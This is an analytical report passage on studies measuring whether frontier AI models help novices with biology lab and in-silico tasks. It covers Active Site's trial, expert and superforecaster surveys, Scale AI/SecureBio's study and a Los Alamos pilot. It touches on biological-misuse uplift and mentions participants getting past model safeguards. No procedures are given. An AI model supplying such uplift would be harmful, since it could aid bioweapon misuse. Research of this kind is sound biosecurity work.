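The estimate for cell culture was nearly right, since 55% of the control arm succeeded, but only 18% succeeded at molecular cloning and 12% at virus production. Participants had to complete every core task to meet the primary outcome, so the two overestimates compounded, and 6.6% finished instead of the estimated 18.8%. Outside experts were also too optimistic. In a survey for a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they forecast 12% without AI and 27% with it.

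With a control rate this low, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. From a starting point of 6.6%, those odds ratios correspond to success rates of 12.3% and 17.4%. So the trial would probably have missed a near doubling of the completion rate. By the formula the planners used, a trial with 90% power to detect that increase would need about 440 people in each arm, nearly six times as many in total as took part.

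A longer study might also have helped by giving more people time to finish. But recruiting more people and running more sessions each add weeks, which is a problem when models change quickly. Measuring progress step by step takes no extra time, and here the researchers learned more from it than from the count of nine finishers. It is a less direct measure, though, because someone who gets further through a procedure may still never complete it.

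### Two new models in the last fortnight

When the trial began, the treatment arm could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models, including o3. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released it and six weeks after the first session. On 18 August, four days before the trial ended, they received Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released on 5 August. GPT-5 was therefore the newest model in the trial by release date.

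GPT-5 was available for 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for five. One figure caption in the paper dates GPT-5's arrival to week five, but the date and session number in the methods section match each other and the model's release date.

Righetti counts four new frontier models during the trial in his METR post, while the paper lists two additions. The figures can both be right, because Righetti's covers launches across the industry and the paper's covers only models that participants could use. The trial allowed only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its firewall blocked other systems, including xAI's Grok. Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025, is a likely candidate for one of the two launches missing from the paper's list, but Righetti does not name his four. The other could be a model from another blocked developer, or a new variant of a family that participants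 already had, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

The comparison between the arms remained valid when models were added, because the organisers had defined the treatment as access to the current leading models of three companies, and the control arm worked through the same weeks without them. The trial therefore gives a fair estimate of what such access did for novices that summer. It doesn't give a separate estimate for GPT-5, because every participant in the treatment arm received it on the same day, and any improvement after that date could equally have come from practice. To separate the two effects, the organisers would have had to randomly choose which participants received GPT-5.

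Most of the evidence therefore concerns the older models. Cell culture, where AI users had their clearest advantage, is the best example, since half of the treatment arm had completed it before GPT-5 arrived. People who had struggled with another task for six weeks had formed habits and chosen materials by then. A new model might have corrected some of those choices, but they had only 48 laboratory hours left to act on its advice.

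### The lag and the capability gap

Preparation took over a year but added almost nothing to the lag, because the organisers gave participants the newest models available on the first day. By then, o3 had been out for 71 days and Claude Opus 4 for 35. The fieldwork ran for 57 days, and the paper came out 180 days after it ended, on 18 February 2026.

The lag at publication was 195 days, measured from the release of GPT-5, the newest model tested. This may understate the lag because GPT-5 arrived late in the trial, so the table also shows the lag from o3, which participants had throughout. The second date, 19 November 2026, is 274 days after publication.

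| | From o3 | From GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 16 April 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| Days from release to first session | 71 | none |
| Days of fieldwork after release | 57 | 15 |
| Days from last session to publication | 180 | 180 |
| Lag at publication | 308 days | 195 days |
| Lag on 19 November 2026 | 582 days | 469 days |
| Capability gap at publication (ECI points) | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Capability gap in November 2026 (ECI points) | about 26 | 23 |

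The gaps at publication use Epoch AI's scores of 147.1 for o3, 150.0 for GPT-5 and 155.9 for the best model of early February 2026. In the September scores, the best early-February model has 156.2, which would widen both gaps by 0.3. The November gaps use Epoch AI's more recent top score of 173. The November gap for o3 is approximate because o3's score may have changed between editions.

Neither column is exactly right, because the models changed during the trial. If each session counts equally and everyone switched from o3 to GPT-5 on the day it came out, the best model in use had an average score of 148.0, and the gap at publication was 7.9 points. In practice, participants used models from three companies. OpenAI's models generated about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%.

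The time between the last session and the paper made up more than half of the lag from o3 and over 90% of the lag from GPT-5. If the paper had appeared 60 days after the fieldwork, on 21 October 2025, GPT-5 Pro would still have led the index, only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5. Four months later, the leader was about 6 points ahead of GPT-5. Some of the work after the fieldwork was hard to speed up, since the team had to analyse chat logs and an advisory board had to weigh the ethical risks of publishing. But shortening the time before publication would have kept the result more current than shortening the trial, because halving the fieldwork would have saved at most about four weeks.

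The time in use is now longer than all the earlier stages, whichever model one counts from. The leader in November 2026 was 23 points ahead of GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### What the null result rules out

The result is strong evidence against the large effect the organisers had planned for. In the treatment arm, 4 of 77 novices finished the sequence with mid-2025 models, eight weeks and no other help. The 95% confidence interval for that completion rate runs from about 2% to 13%, far below the 40% in the plan and the 27% in the forecasts. The interval for the difference between the arms runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the control arm to 6.9 points in favour of the treatment arm.

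The trial is much weaker evidence against a doubling. An increase of 6.9 points would take the control rate from 6.6% to 13.5%, slightly more than double. Someone asking whether a typical novice would succeed can reasonably treat these rates as similar, because most people fail at either one. But a risk analyst may care about the expected number of successes among everyone who tries, which doubles when the success rate doubles, however low that rate was. The pooled estimate does not rule out a doubling, since its upper limit is a 2.62-fold increase for a typical task.

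The trial was also easier than a real attacker's task in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, simplified some of the steps, and never asked participants to connect the tasks into one procedure. But participants had only 156 hours and could not consult anybody, whereas a determined person might take a year and find help. These differences affect the success rates of both arms, and it is not obvious whether they would raise or lower the uplift.

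The participants' skill with the models is another limit. According to Hong and colleagues, 40% of the treatment arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose the fault. The true share may be lower, because the count covers OpenAI's and Google's models but lacks file data for Anthropic's. People who used the models more did not clearly do better at cell culture (estimated odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the last week, the treatment arm found the models less useful than it had in week two, while the control arm had grown more confident that AI would have helped them.

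For these reasons, Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable for estimating "worst-case frontier risk" or the risk from models combined with better interfaces, specialist biology software or automated laboratory equipment. The trial also leaves out people with some scientific training, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. They may well benefit from a new model before novices do, so a developer could find no uplift for novices when the model already helps trained people considerably.

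### What went wrong in molecular cloning

One explanation for the null result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily learn from text. If so, better models would make little difference. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice, in which case the finding could become outdated as soon as the advice improved. The molecular cloning results give some evidence on this, because participants made choices at a computer before starting any bench work.

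Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong answers at this stage. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the control arm did, but they requested the correct materials at a similar rate. Joe Torres, the trial's senior author, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

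In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a closer analysis of the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had found that 60 people in the treatment arm requested materials for molecular cloning and that 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the lab work. But many of the 56 had ordered several options, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four more chose the right materials but the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded.

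The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the original coding. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle poorly written questions much better. They conclude that future trials with newer models could find greater uplift.

By a rough calculation, if a better model had led all 60 people to the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 of the 77 people in the treatment arm (32%) would have completed molecular cloning, against 18% in the control arm. The risk ratio would have risen from 0.85 to about 1.75 with no improvement in anybody's manual skill. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who made the right choices may have been more careful workers than the 31 who didn't. It also covers only one task,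 and the same correction may not apply to virus production, which had a low success rate too.

The reanalysis weakens the claim that a lack of tacit knowledge alone held participants back, but it does not show that tacit knowledge was unimportant. Even on the favourable count, 17 of the 29 people with the right materials and method failed in the lab.

### Newer models, but no newer trial

Benchmarks published since the trial suggest that the models have improved at relevant work. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may bear on real-world risk. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, tested AI agents on 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting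 raw experimental data, and reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. These gains are a reason to expect more uplift, but they don't show how much, since in 2025 models had strong benchmark scores and the laboratory result was still null.

When Active Site published the results, it described them as a snapshot of mid-2025 and committed to repeating and refining the method. No repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published by late November 2026, so forecasters who want a measured success rate for novices in a laboratory still have to start from the 2025 figure.

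## The forecasts built on Active Site's result

In August 2025, before publishing its trial, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and skilled forecasters. It asked the institute to gather predictions of the result and record how the result changed people's views of biological risk. The institute surveyed 77 people, then surveyed them again after telling them what the trial had found. They sharply lowered their forecasts of what novices could do with AI and slightly lowered their forecasts of a major outbreak. They also predicted the results of future trials, as far ahead as 2030, based on a trial that tested models from mid-2025.

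### Predictions before the result

The institute recruited 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. It asked them what share of novices in each arm would complete all three core tasks. The last column of the table shows the median forecast with AI divided by the median forecast without it.

| Group | Internet only | With AI | Implied risk ratio |
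|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% | – |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Observed in the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Every group overestimated the novices, and the virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated them most. The institute warns that the groups are small and the differences between them noisy. On the forecast with AI, the difference between the virologists and everyone else had a p-value of 0.065. When the institute repeatedly resampled the responses, superforecasters still had the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest in more than three-quarters of the samples.

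The virologists were mostly wrong about how people would do without AI. They expected AI to multiply success by about 1.3, almost exactly the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core sequence with their pooled model. The whole group's medians imply a much higher ratio, 2.25, but it still falls just inside that model's credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Dividing one median by another only approximates what individual forecasters believed. Still, the trial, whose confidence interval excluded 27%, clearly gave stronger evidence against the success rates they predicted than against the ratio.

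### How the result changed the risk forecasts

The institute also asked for the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether from a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten of them superforecasters and none of them virologists, had a median of 0.18% and a range almost as wide. Most of the disagreement about outbreaks therefore seems to come from something other than differing views on how well novices do in a laboratory.

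Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again. By then they knew the result and had seen each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median for the 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the median of the most accurate group fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

That is a fall of a third, but it is hard to know how much of it the trial caused. The institute had no comparison group that saw the other forecasts but not the result, so some people may have changed their forecasts only to be closer to everyone else's. The starting point is also slightly uncertain, because the institute's text gives the first-round median for all 77 forecasters as 0.3%, while a note to one of its charts gives 0.2%. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, since almost three times as many people lowered their forecasts as raised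 them.

The institute then asked what people would think if a 2026 repeat, with the same design but newer models, produced a larger effect. If 25% succeeded with AI and still only 5% without it, the median outbreak forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. These points lie close to a straight line:

R ≈ 0.2 + 0.02 × s,

where R is the outbreak risk in percent and s is the percentage of novices who succeed. On this reading, each extra percentage point of novice success adds about 0.02 points of risk, and about 0.2% would remain if no novice ever succeeded. A remainder of that kind makes sense, because accidents and attacks by trained people do not depend on novices. It also helps to explain why the forecasters' reaction to the trial was small.

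The forecasts are not fully consistent, however. Before the result, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices to succeed with AI and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%, but on the line above, a 27% success rate corresponds to a risk above 0.7%. The mismatch may arise because the medians for different questions can come from different people, or because people changed their reasoning between the two surveys. Even so, a conditional forecast of this kind is a weak guide to what the same people would forecast if the condition came true.

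### From mid-2025 models to 2030

After seeing the result, most forecasters lowered their predictions for the AI arm in future trials. They still expected success to rise over time, with median forecasts of 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The next table shows these forecasts beside the capability gap between the frontier and GPT-5, the newest model in the trial. The gaps are for the middle of each year and assume the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year.

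| Year | Forecast | Median | Middle half of forecasts | Projected gap from GPT-5 (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Success with AI in a repeat | 7% | 6% to 7.5% | 13 |
| 2028 | Large human-caused outbreak | 0.2% | narrower than before the result | 41 |
| 2030 | Success with AI in a repeat | 11% | 8% to 15% | 69 |

Each of these forecasts used the result slightly differently. It was the direct starting point for the 2026 forecast, because the question was about the same trial with newer models. For 2030, the forecasters had to add four more years of expected progress. The 2028 forecast combines a view about novices in that year with views about motives, accidents and safeguards. In each case, the latest measurement of how much AI helps was from summer 2025. The second survey cannot have taken place before November 2025, so GPT-5 was already about three months old when the forecasters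 revised their numbers.

Write s(t) for the success rate with AI at time t. A simple forecast is

s(t) = s₀ + g × (t − t₀),

where s₀ is the rate at the time of the trial, t₀, and g is the yearly increase. The trial measured s₀ as 5.2%, with an uncertainty of several points. A single trial cannot measure g, because that takes results from at least two dates. The forecasters had to get g from somewhere else, and their medians imply that it is small. The rate rises by 1.8 points in the first year and then by one point a year until 2030. Relative to its level, that is growth of about a third in the first year and about 12% a year afterwards, so the median forecasts have progress slowing down just as the models move furthest from those the trial tested.

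### The case for starting from the trial

In his post for METR, Righetti argues that the measured baseline for unaided novices will make later results easier to interpret. If a future trial found an uplift of 15 percentage points, analysts would know what that meant for policy. With a 6.6% success rate in the control arm, about 22% of people with AI would have succeeded, twice the median forecast for 2030.

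The result also corrected people's mistaken inference that, because models did very well on written biology questions, novices using them would do well in a laboratory. The forecasters who allowed most for beginners' failures came closest to the result, so it was reasonable for the others to move towards them. A forecaster would need a good reason to ignore the only large trial of its kind.

There are also reasons to expect this measure to grow slowly. A participant has to complete every core task to count as a success, so a model that helps greatly with one task may add few finishers. The participants in the imagined repeats would still be novices with eight weeks and no human help, and better advice might do little for the parts of the work that require manual skill. The AI arm had also finished slightly behind the control arm, which would be surprising if a large increase were already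 under way.

The middle half of the outbreak forecasts also covered a much smaller range in the second survey, which the institute takes as a sign that shared evidence built consensus. If they are accurate, closely grouped forecasts are more useful to a decision-maker than forecasts with a 200-fold spread.

### The case against

The clearest warning sign is how narrow the 2026 forecast is. Half the forecasters gave a figure between 6% and 7.5%, a range of 1.5 percentage points, when one participant in an arm of 77 accounts for 1.3 points. Only one possible count, five successes, falls in that range, so even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, a repeat of the same size would have an 18% chance of landing there. The range shows how much forecasters differed from one another rather than how uncertain each one was, so it does not prove overconfidence. It does suggest that most of them started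 from the observed rates and adjusted them very little.

Psychologists call this anchoring when the adjustment is too small, and there are several reasons to think it should have been larger.

The first is in the trial's own data. The forecasters' median of 7% for 2026 is close to the control arm's 6.6%, so it implies almost no uplift if that baseline holds. Yet the pooled model already estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence with 2025 AI models. Applied to a baseline of 6.6%, that gives 8.7%, more than the forecasters expected from 2026 models. The pooled estimate is uncertain, but it draws on far more data than the four successes behind the 5.2%, so it is at least as good a starting point.

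The reanalysis of molecular cloning by Rodriguez and colleagues points to the same conclusion. By the rough calculation in the previous section, better advice would have raised the number who completed cloning from 12 to about 25. Four of the original 12 completed the whole core sequence. If the same third of the 25 had done so, about eight people would have finished, or 10.7%. That is almost the median forecast for 2030, and it assumes improvement in only one kind of advice. The estimate, like the calculation it builds on, is probably too high for that one change, but it leaves out any help a newer model might give with the other two tasks.

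The forecasters' new consensus may make the 2026 and 2030 figures look more certain than they are. The median of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical single forecast because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel. When everyone starts from the same old measurement, their mistakes tend to point in the same direction, and taking the median doesn't remove them.

A repeat of the same size might not settle the question either, because a trial this small would probably miss even a rise to the 11% forecast for 2030. People could then take a second null result as confirmation that AI doesn't help, even though the underlying rate with AI had doubled.

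### A capability that experts placed after 2030

The institute had an earlier reason to doubt forecasts of slow progress. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The experts then considered 13 scenarios in which AI models had reached some new capability by early 2026. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% in the scenario where a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

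The experts also forecast when models would reach each capability, with most dates falling between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent expected models to match the top team on the virology test only after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio, which had developed the test, to measure how human teams performed on it, and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a group of top virologists. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, and the study came out in July.

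By the time the study appeared, models had a capability that its respondents had placed at least five years away, though models may not yet have had it when the experts answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, says models reached it in the months after the survey, but one of its headings describes the experts as underestimating current models. Either way, the timing error was large. The summary adds that models had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

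By their own conditional forecasts, the experts should now have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.3% to closer to 1.5%. A few months later the institute ran its first survey for the Active Site trial, with a different mix of respondents and a slightly broader definition of a catastrophe. The median was again 0.3%. People may not update their forecasts as they said they would once the condition is met, or the respondents may have been allowing for safeguards. In the 2025 study, the median expert gave a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but only 0.4% if developers also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Developers had strengthened their safeguards by the autumn of 2025, which could account for part of the difference, but they could not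 impose the screening law. The two surveys cannot separate these explanations.

In the institute's surveys, experts expected models to match virologists on a written test years later than they did, and overestimated how much models of that standard would help a novice. Both errors involve o3, which the trial's participants had throughout. A forecaster who corrects only for the overestimate of uplift will expect too little from future models, while one who corrects only for the underestimate of progress will expect too much, since test scores had already risen far ahead of laboratory results in 2025. The forecasts for 2026 and 2030 clearly correct for the overestimate of uplift, but a correction for the underestimate of progress is much harder to find.

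In its post on the trial, the institute wonders whether the forecasts for future repeats of the trial will turn out differently from forecasts of benchmarks, where models have exceeded most people's near-term expectations.

### What has changed since

Nobody can test the 7% forecast yet, because no repeat of the trial has appeared. The available checks cover only its inputs, and most suggest that the models have improved faster than the small rise from 5.2% to 7% would imply.

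Models have continued to improve on the virology test. The Hindustan Times article reports that the latest models in 2026 scored 55% to 61%, against an average of 22% for individual experts on their portions of the test, and describes the models as on a par with teams of top virologists. Even dated from these scores instead of o3's, the capability arrived at least four years before the median forecast of "after 2030". In April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 reached the trial's participants, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their biological filters switched off. The models exceeded all expert scores on SecureBio's fixed question sets, and their results on longer tasks were strong but less conclusive.

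Such scores misled forecasters before the trial, so they matter less here than the finding by Rodriguez and colleagues that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants. If the models also avoid those mistakes in real use, people using them should do better in the laboratory, at least at molecular cloning.

Other biosecurity researchers have questioned whether novices' failures are reassuring. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and that security professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a protection. If they are right, the share of novices who complete a demanding sequence in eight weeks may be a poor proxy for the risk, and even an accurate forecast of that share could miss the danger. The institute's respondents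 disagreed in part, since most thought that success in the trial's tasks was closely associated with the ability to complete a full virus-production procedure over several months.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun updating its risk forecasts much more often. In September 2026 it introduced a public dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the probability of catastrophes, including biological ones. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation every week. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, which a single trial cannot show. The best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

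A weekly forecast can reflect a new model or safeguard within days, whereas the expert survey needed three months between its two rounds. But weekly forecasting does not shorten the lag in the uplift evidence itself. A forecasting model that searches in November 2026 for novices' success rate in a laboratory will find the same summer 2025 trial that the 65 forecasters saw. It could anchor on 5.2% every week, as they may have done.

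## Two cheaper biology studies: Scale AI with SecureBio, and Los Alamos

Two groups ran simpler studies than Active Site's trial but published them with a longer lag. Active Site's trial needed an equipped laboratory, 153 volunteers and eight weeks of sessions. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with SecureBio on a study that people did entirely at a computer. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a laboratory study with only ten people.

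### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, most of them benchmarks built to test models directly. They had up to an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

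Ten participants, most with backgrounds such as English, psychology or film, did the written and multiple-choice questions. They alternated between working with AI and with only the internet, so each person served as their own control. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to a study arm, and most did a single coding task.

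People in the AI condition could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models, and could check one model's answer against another's. They received Claude Opus 4 when Anthropic released it. They could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes up what it finds. People in the control condition could do ordinary web searches without AI summaries.

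The novices did better with AI on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues report 4.16 times greater accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so the risk ratio, the measure used for Active Site's trial, is about 3.5.

| Task set | Novices with AI | Scores for comparison |
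|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% for novices without AI, 22.2% for experts |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% for novices without AI, 31.0% for experts, 41.1% for the average model alone |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% for experts, 49.2% for models alone |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% for models alone |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% for the best model alone |
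| Long-Form Virology | 53.4% | 58.2% for novices without AI |

Long-Form Virology was the exception, and the difference between the two groups on it was not statistically significant. Both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, which probably removed much of the work that a model could have saved them.

Ten people gave most of the answers in the study, so the result depends heavily on who they were, even though repeated answers from the same person make the estimate more precise. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which a typical novice would not have.

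Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had an hour and a half. The comparison shows that a novice with good models and plenty of time can outscore an expert working quickly without AI.

On most sets, the best model working alone did even better than the novices with AI. On the molecular biology test, the novices with AI scored about half as high as the models did alone. About 83% of the notes from the AI condition mentioned checking a model's output, and people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A practised user would probably have gained more from the same models.

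The paper reports that 89.6% of participants had no difficulty getting past safeguards, but this claim is weaker than it looks. The figure is the share whose written notes an AI model classified as showing no difficulty, so anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty. The percentages in this part of the paper also fit a total of 77, more than the 57 people in the study, so they probably count a person once for each task set.

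Active Site's laboratory trial, published eight days earlier, found no significant uplift among novices who used several of the same models. Scale AI acknowledges in its summary that people would still have to turn the knowledge into real-world action. Scale AI's study therefore measures the part of the work where models help most, and its result cannot replace a new laboratory trial, however recent the models.

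### Where the months went

Zhang and colleagues do not give dates for the sessions, but they say that Claude Opus 4 was released halfway through data collection, on 22 May 2025, and that the group of ten worked for two months. If those two months covered all of the data collection, it ran from late April to late June 2025. They published the study on 26 February 2026.

| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
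|---|---|---|
| Release of o3 to first session | 10 weeks | about 1 week |
| Fieldwork | 8 weeks | about 2 months |
| Last session to publication | 6 months | about 8 months |
| Lag at publication, from o3 | 308 days | 316 days |
| Lag at publication, from the newest model | 195 days | 280 days |
| Publication to 19 November 2026 | 274 days | 266 days |

Only the time before fieldwork got shorter, by about nine weeks, and a longer wait for publication offset that. Claude Opus 4 was the newest model in the Scale AI study, but only 11% of participants used it, so it is fairer to measure the lag from o3. Measured that way, the two studies were equally late, and both had a capability gap of about 9 points on Epoch's index at publication.

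The fieldwork could have been much shorter. The written and multiple-choice sets took at most 816 hours, calculated by multiplying the time limits by the number of questions and the number of people who answered each one. That is about two full-time weeks for each of the ten participants. The total doubles if the paper counts people separately for each condition. At the $28 an hour that Scale paid, the 816 hours cost under $23,000. Forty people could have done the same work in a few days. Laboratory trials can't be shortened this way, because cells take time to grow and novices need time to fail and try again.

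The eight months after the last session are harder to explain. Most of the questions had fixed answers, so the researchers could have scored them almost at once. They analysed the participants' notes in detail, and the paper's reference list shows that they were still consulting web pages in late August. They also wrote a justification for publishing despite the risk of misuse. But the main estimate did not depend on the analysis of the notes, so they could have published a short report with the estimate, its interval and the model versions in July 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5.

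### Ten people in a Los Alamos laboratory

OpenAI (2024) announced on 10 July 2024 that it would work with Los Alamos on the first test of multimodal models in a laboratory. It planned to measure how much GPT-4o, with vision and voice, helped experts and novices with standard procedures. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said that the team wanted to "quantify and assess" this help. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) mentioned engineered *E. coli* that produce insulin, so the main task was already settled.

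The Los Alamos study, which appeared in December 2025, was much smaller. The team recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five, chosen at random, could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone tried to complete a three-day procedure with harmless bacteria, and anyone who failed could try once more. The laboratory then tested the finished samples for the intended product.

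| | Internet only (5 people) | With ChatGPT (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Test confirmed the product | 2 | 3 |

The ChatGPT group did better on all three counts, but only by one or two people. If AI made no difference, chance would put that group at least this far ahead about a quarter of the time on the first-attempt count, and half the time on each of the other two. With five people in each arm, the difference would have to be at least four people to reach the usual level of statistical significance.

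The team learned more from watching people work. It first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see, hear and speak. Volunteers found its interruptions distracting and had trouble pointing the camera at their work. The model also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary named after this error, notes that such a confident mistake can waste hours of work. The team saw fewer of these problems after it switched to o1 with OpenAI's Deep Research tool.

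The project took 17 months from announcement to paper. o1 came out in December 2024, so the lag at publication was about a year, or about ten months counting from the launch of Deep Research in February 2025. The lag would have been longer if the team had kept to GPT-4o, which was already available when the project began.

The sessions with Deep Research probably took place between February and the end of June 2025, because Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) described the findings on 2 July. The article said the findings showed ways AI can raise novices' skills, but it gave no numbers and did not name the model. For five months, readers lacked the evidence to judge how strong or how old the findings were.

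OpenAI had needed the answer much earlier, in September 2024, when it released o1-preview, an early version of the model. It had to judge whether the model could meaningfully help novices in the laboratory while its hands-on test was still in development.

### Description or an estimate

The Los Alamos team argues that future studies should focus on how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing whether uplift exists, because regulators and developers do not currently face a single yes-or-no decision that one result could settle. It recommends recording the mistakes people make and how they recover, and giving these observations as much weight as success rates. An observed mistake can suggest a safeguard. If novices depend on a model's instructions for operating equipment, for example, developers could train the model to refuse such requests.

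The team considers uplift studies too slow to run for every new model, and says even a change to the interface could alter the result. Forecasters who know only how many people succeeded with an old model also have little basis for judging why the others failed, and so whether a better model would help.

In place of the usual power calculation, the team suggests a rule of thumb. If q is the chance that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt, the group with AI should have about 1/q people. A very determined attacker with q = 1% would call for at least 100. By this rule, the pilot's five people represent someone with a 20% chance of giving up after each failure. The rule also leaves much to luck. The chance that n people show at least one case of an event with probability q is

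1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

which is only 63% for 100 people and an event with a probability of 1%. Researchers who wanted a 95% chance would need about 300.

The main objection is that developers do make yes-or-no decisions. OpenAI's "High" level and Anthropic's CB-1 both depend on how much a model helps people, so a developer needs an estimate and some idea of how wrong it could be. In the Los Alamos pilot, the uplift at the first attempt was 40 percentage points, but a standard method for small samples gives a 95% interval from 16 points worse with AI to 73 points better. A developer could not use that result to justify adding or removing safeguards.

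An estimate is also easier to build on because later studies can use it as a baseline, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out. Hong and colleagues' main result was null, but their pooled estimate at least rules out a very large average benefit from the models of mid-2025. The observation that volunteers looked for a red button doesn't support any comparable conclusion.

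Descriptions of how people use a model also go out of date. The red-button error became less of a problem when the team changed models, before the main experiment began. A description from 2025 may be as uninformative about 2026 as an old success rate, unless it separates the model's mistakes from the users'.

Researchers can compare success rates in a larger trial and still observe participants closely, at moderate cost. If the true first-attempt success rates were 20% and 60%, as in the pilot, about 23 people in each arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With more observers or more weeks, the team could have watched 46 people as closely as it watched ten. Detecting a smaller effect would take far more people. Active Site's trial produced both success counts and detailed records, and Rodriguez and colleagues later used its chat logs and notebooks to trace many of the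 molecular cloning failures to wrong choices of materials. *Press the Red Button, Dave* is sympathetic to the team's emphasis on mechanisms but also calls for larger studies that keep the laboratory work.

The team's plan for keeping up with new models also needs a larger study. The team proposes running one or a few large experiments to find where uplift occurs, then turning those points into computer-based tests that evaluators can repeat on each new model. With only five people using AI, an observer can see that a difficulty exists but can't tell whether it is common enough to deserve a test.

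## METR's developer productivity trials

METR published an uplift trial of AI coding tools in July 2025 and started a second, with newer tools, the next month. In February 2026, it announced that it could not rely on the new data, mainly because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

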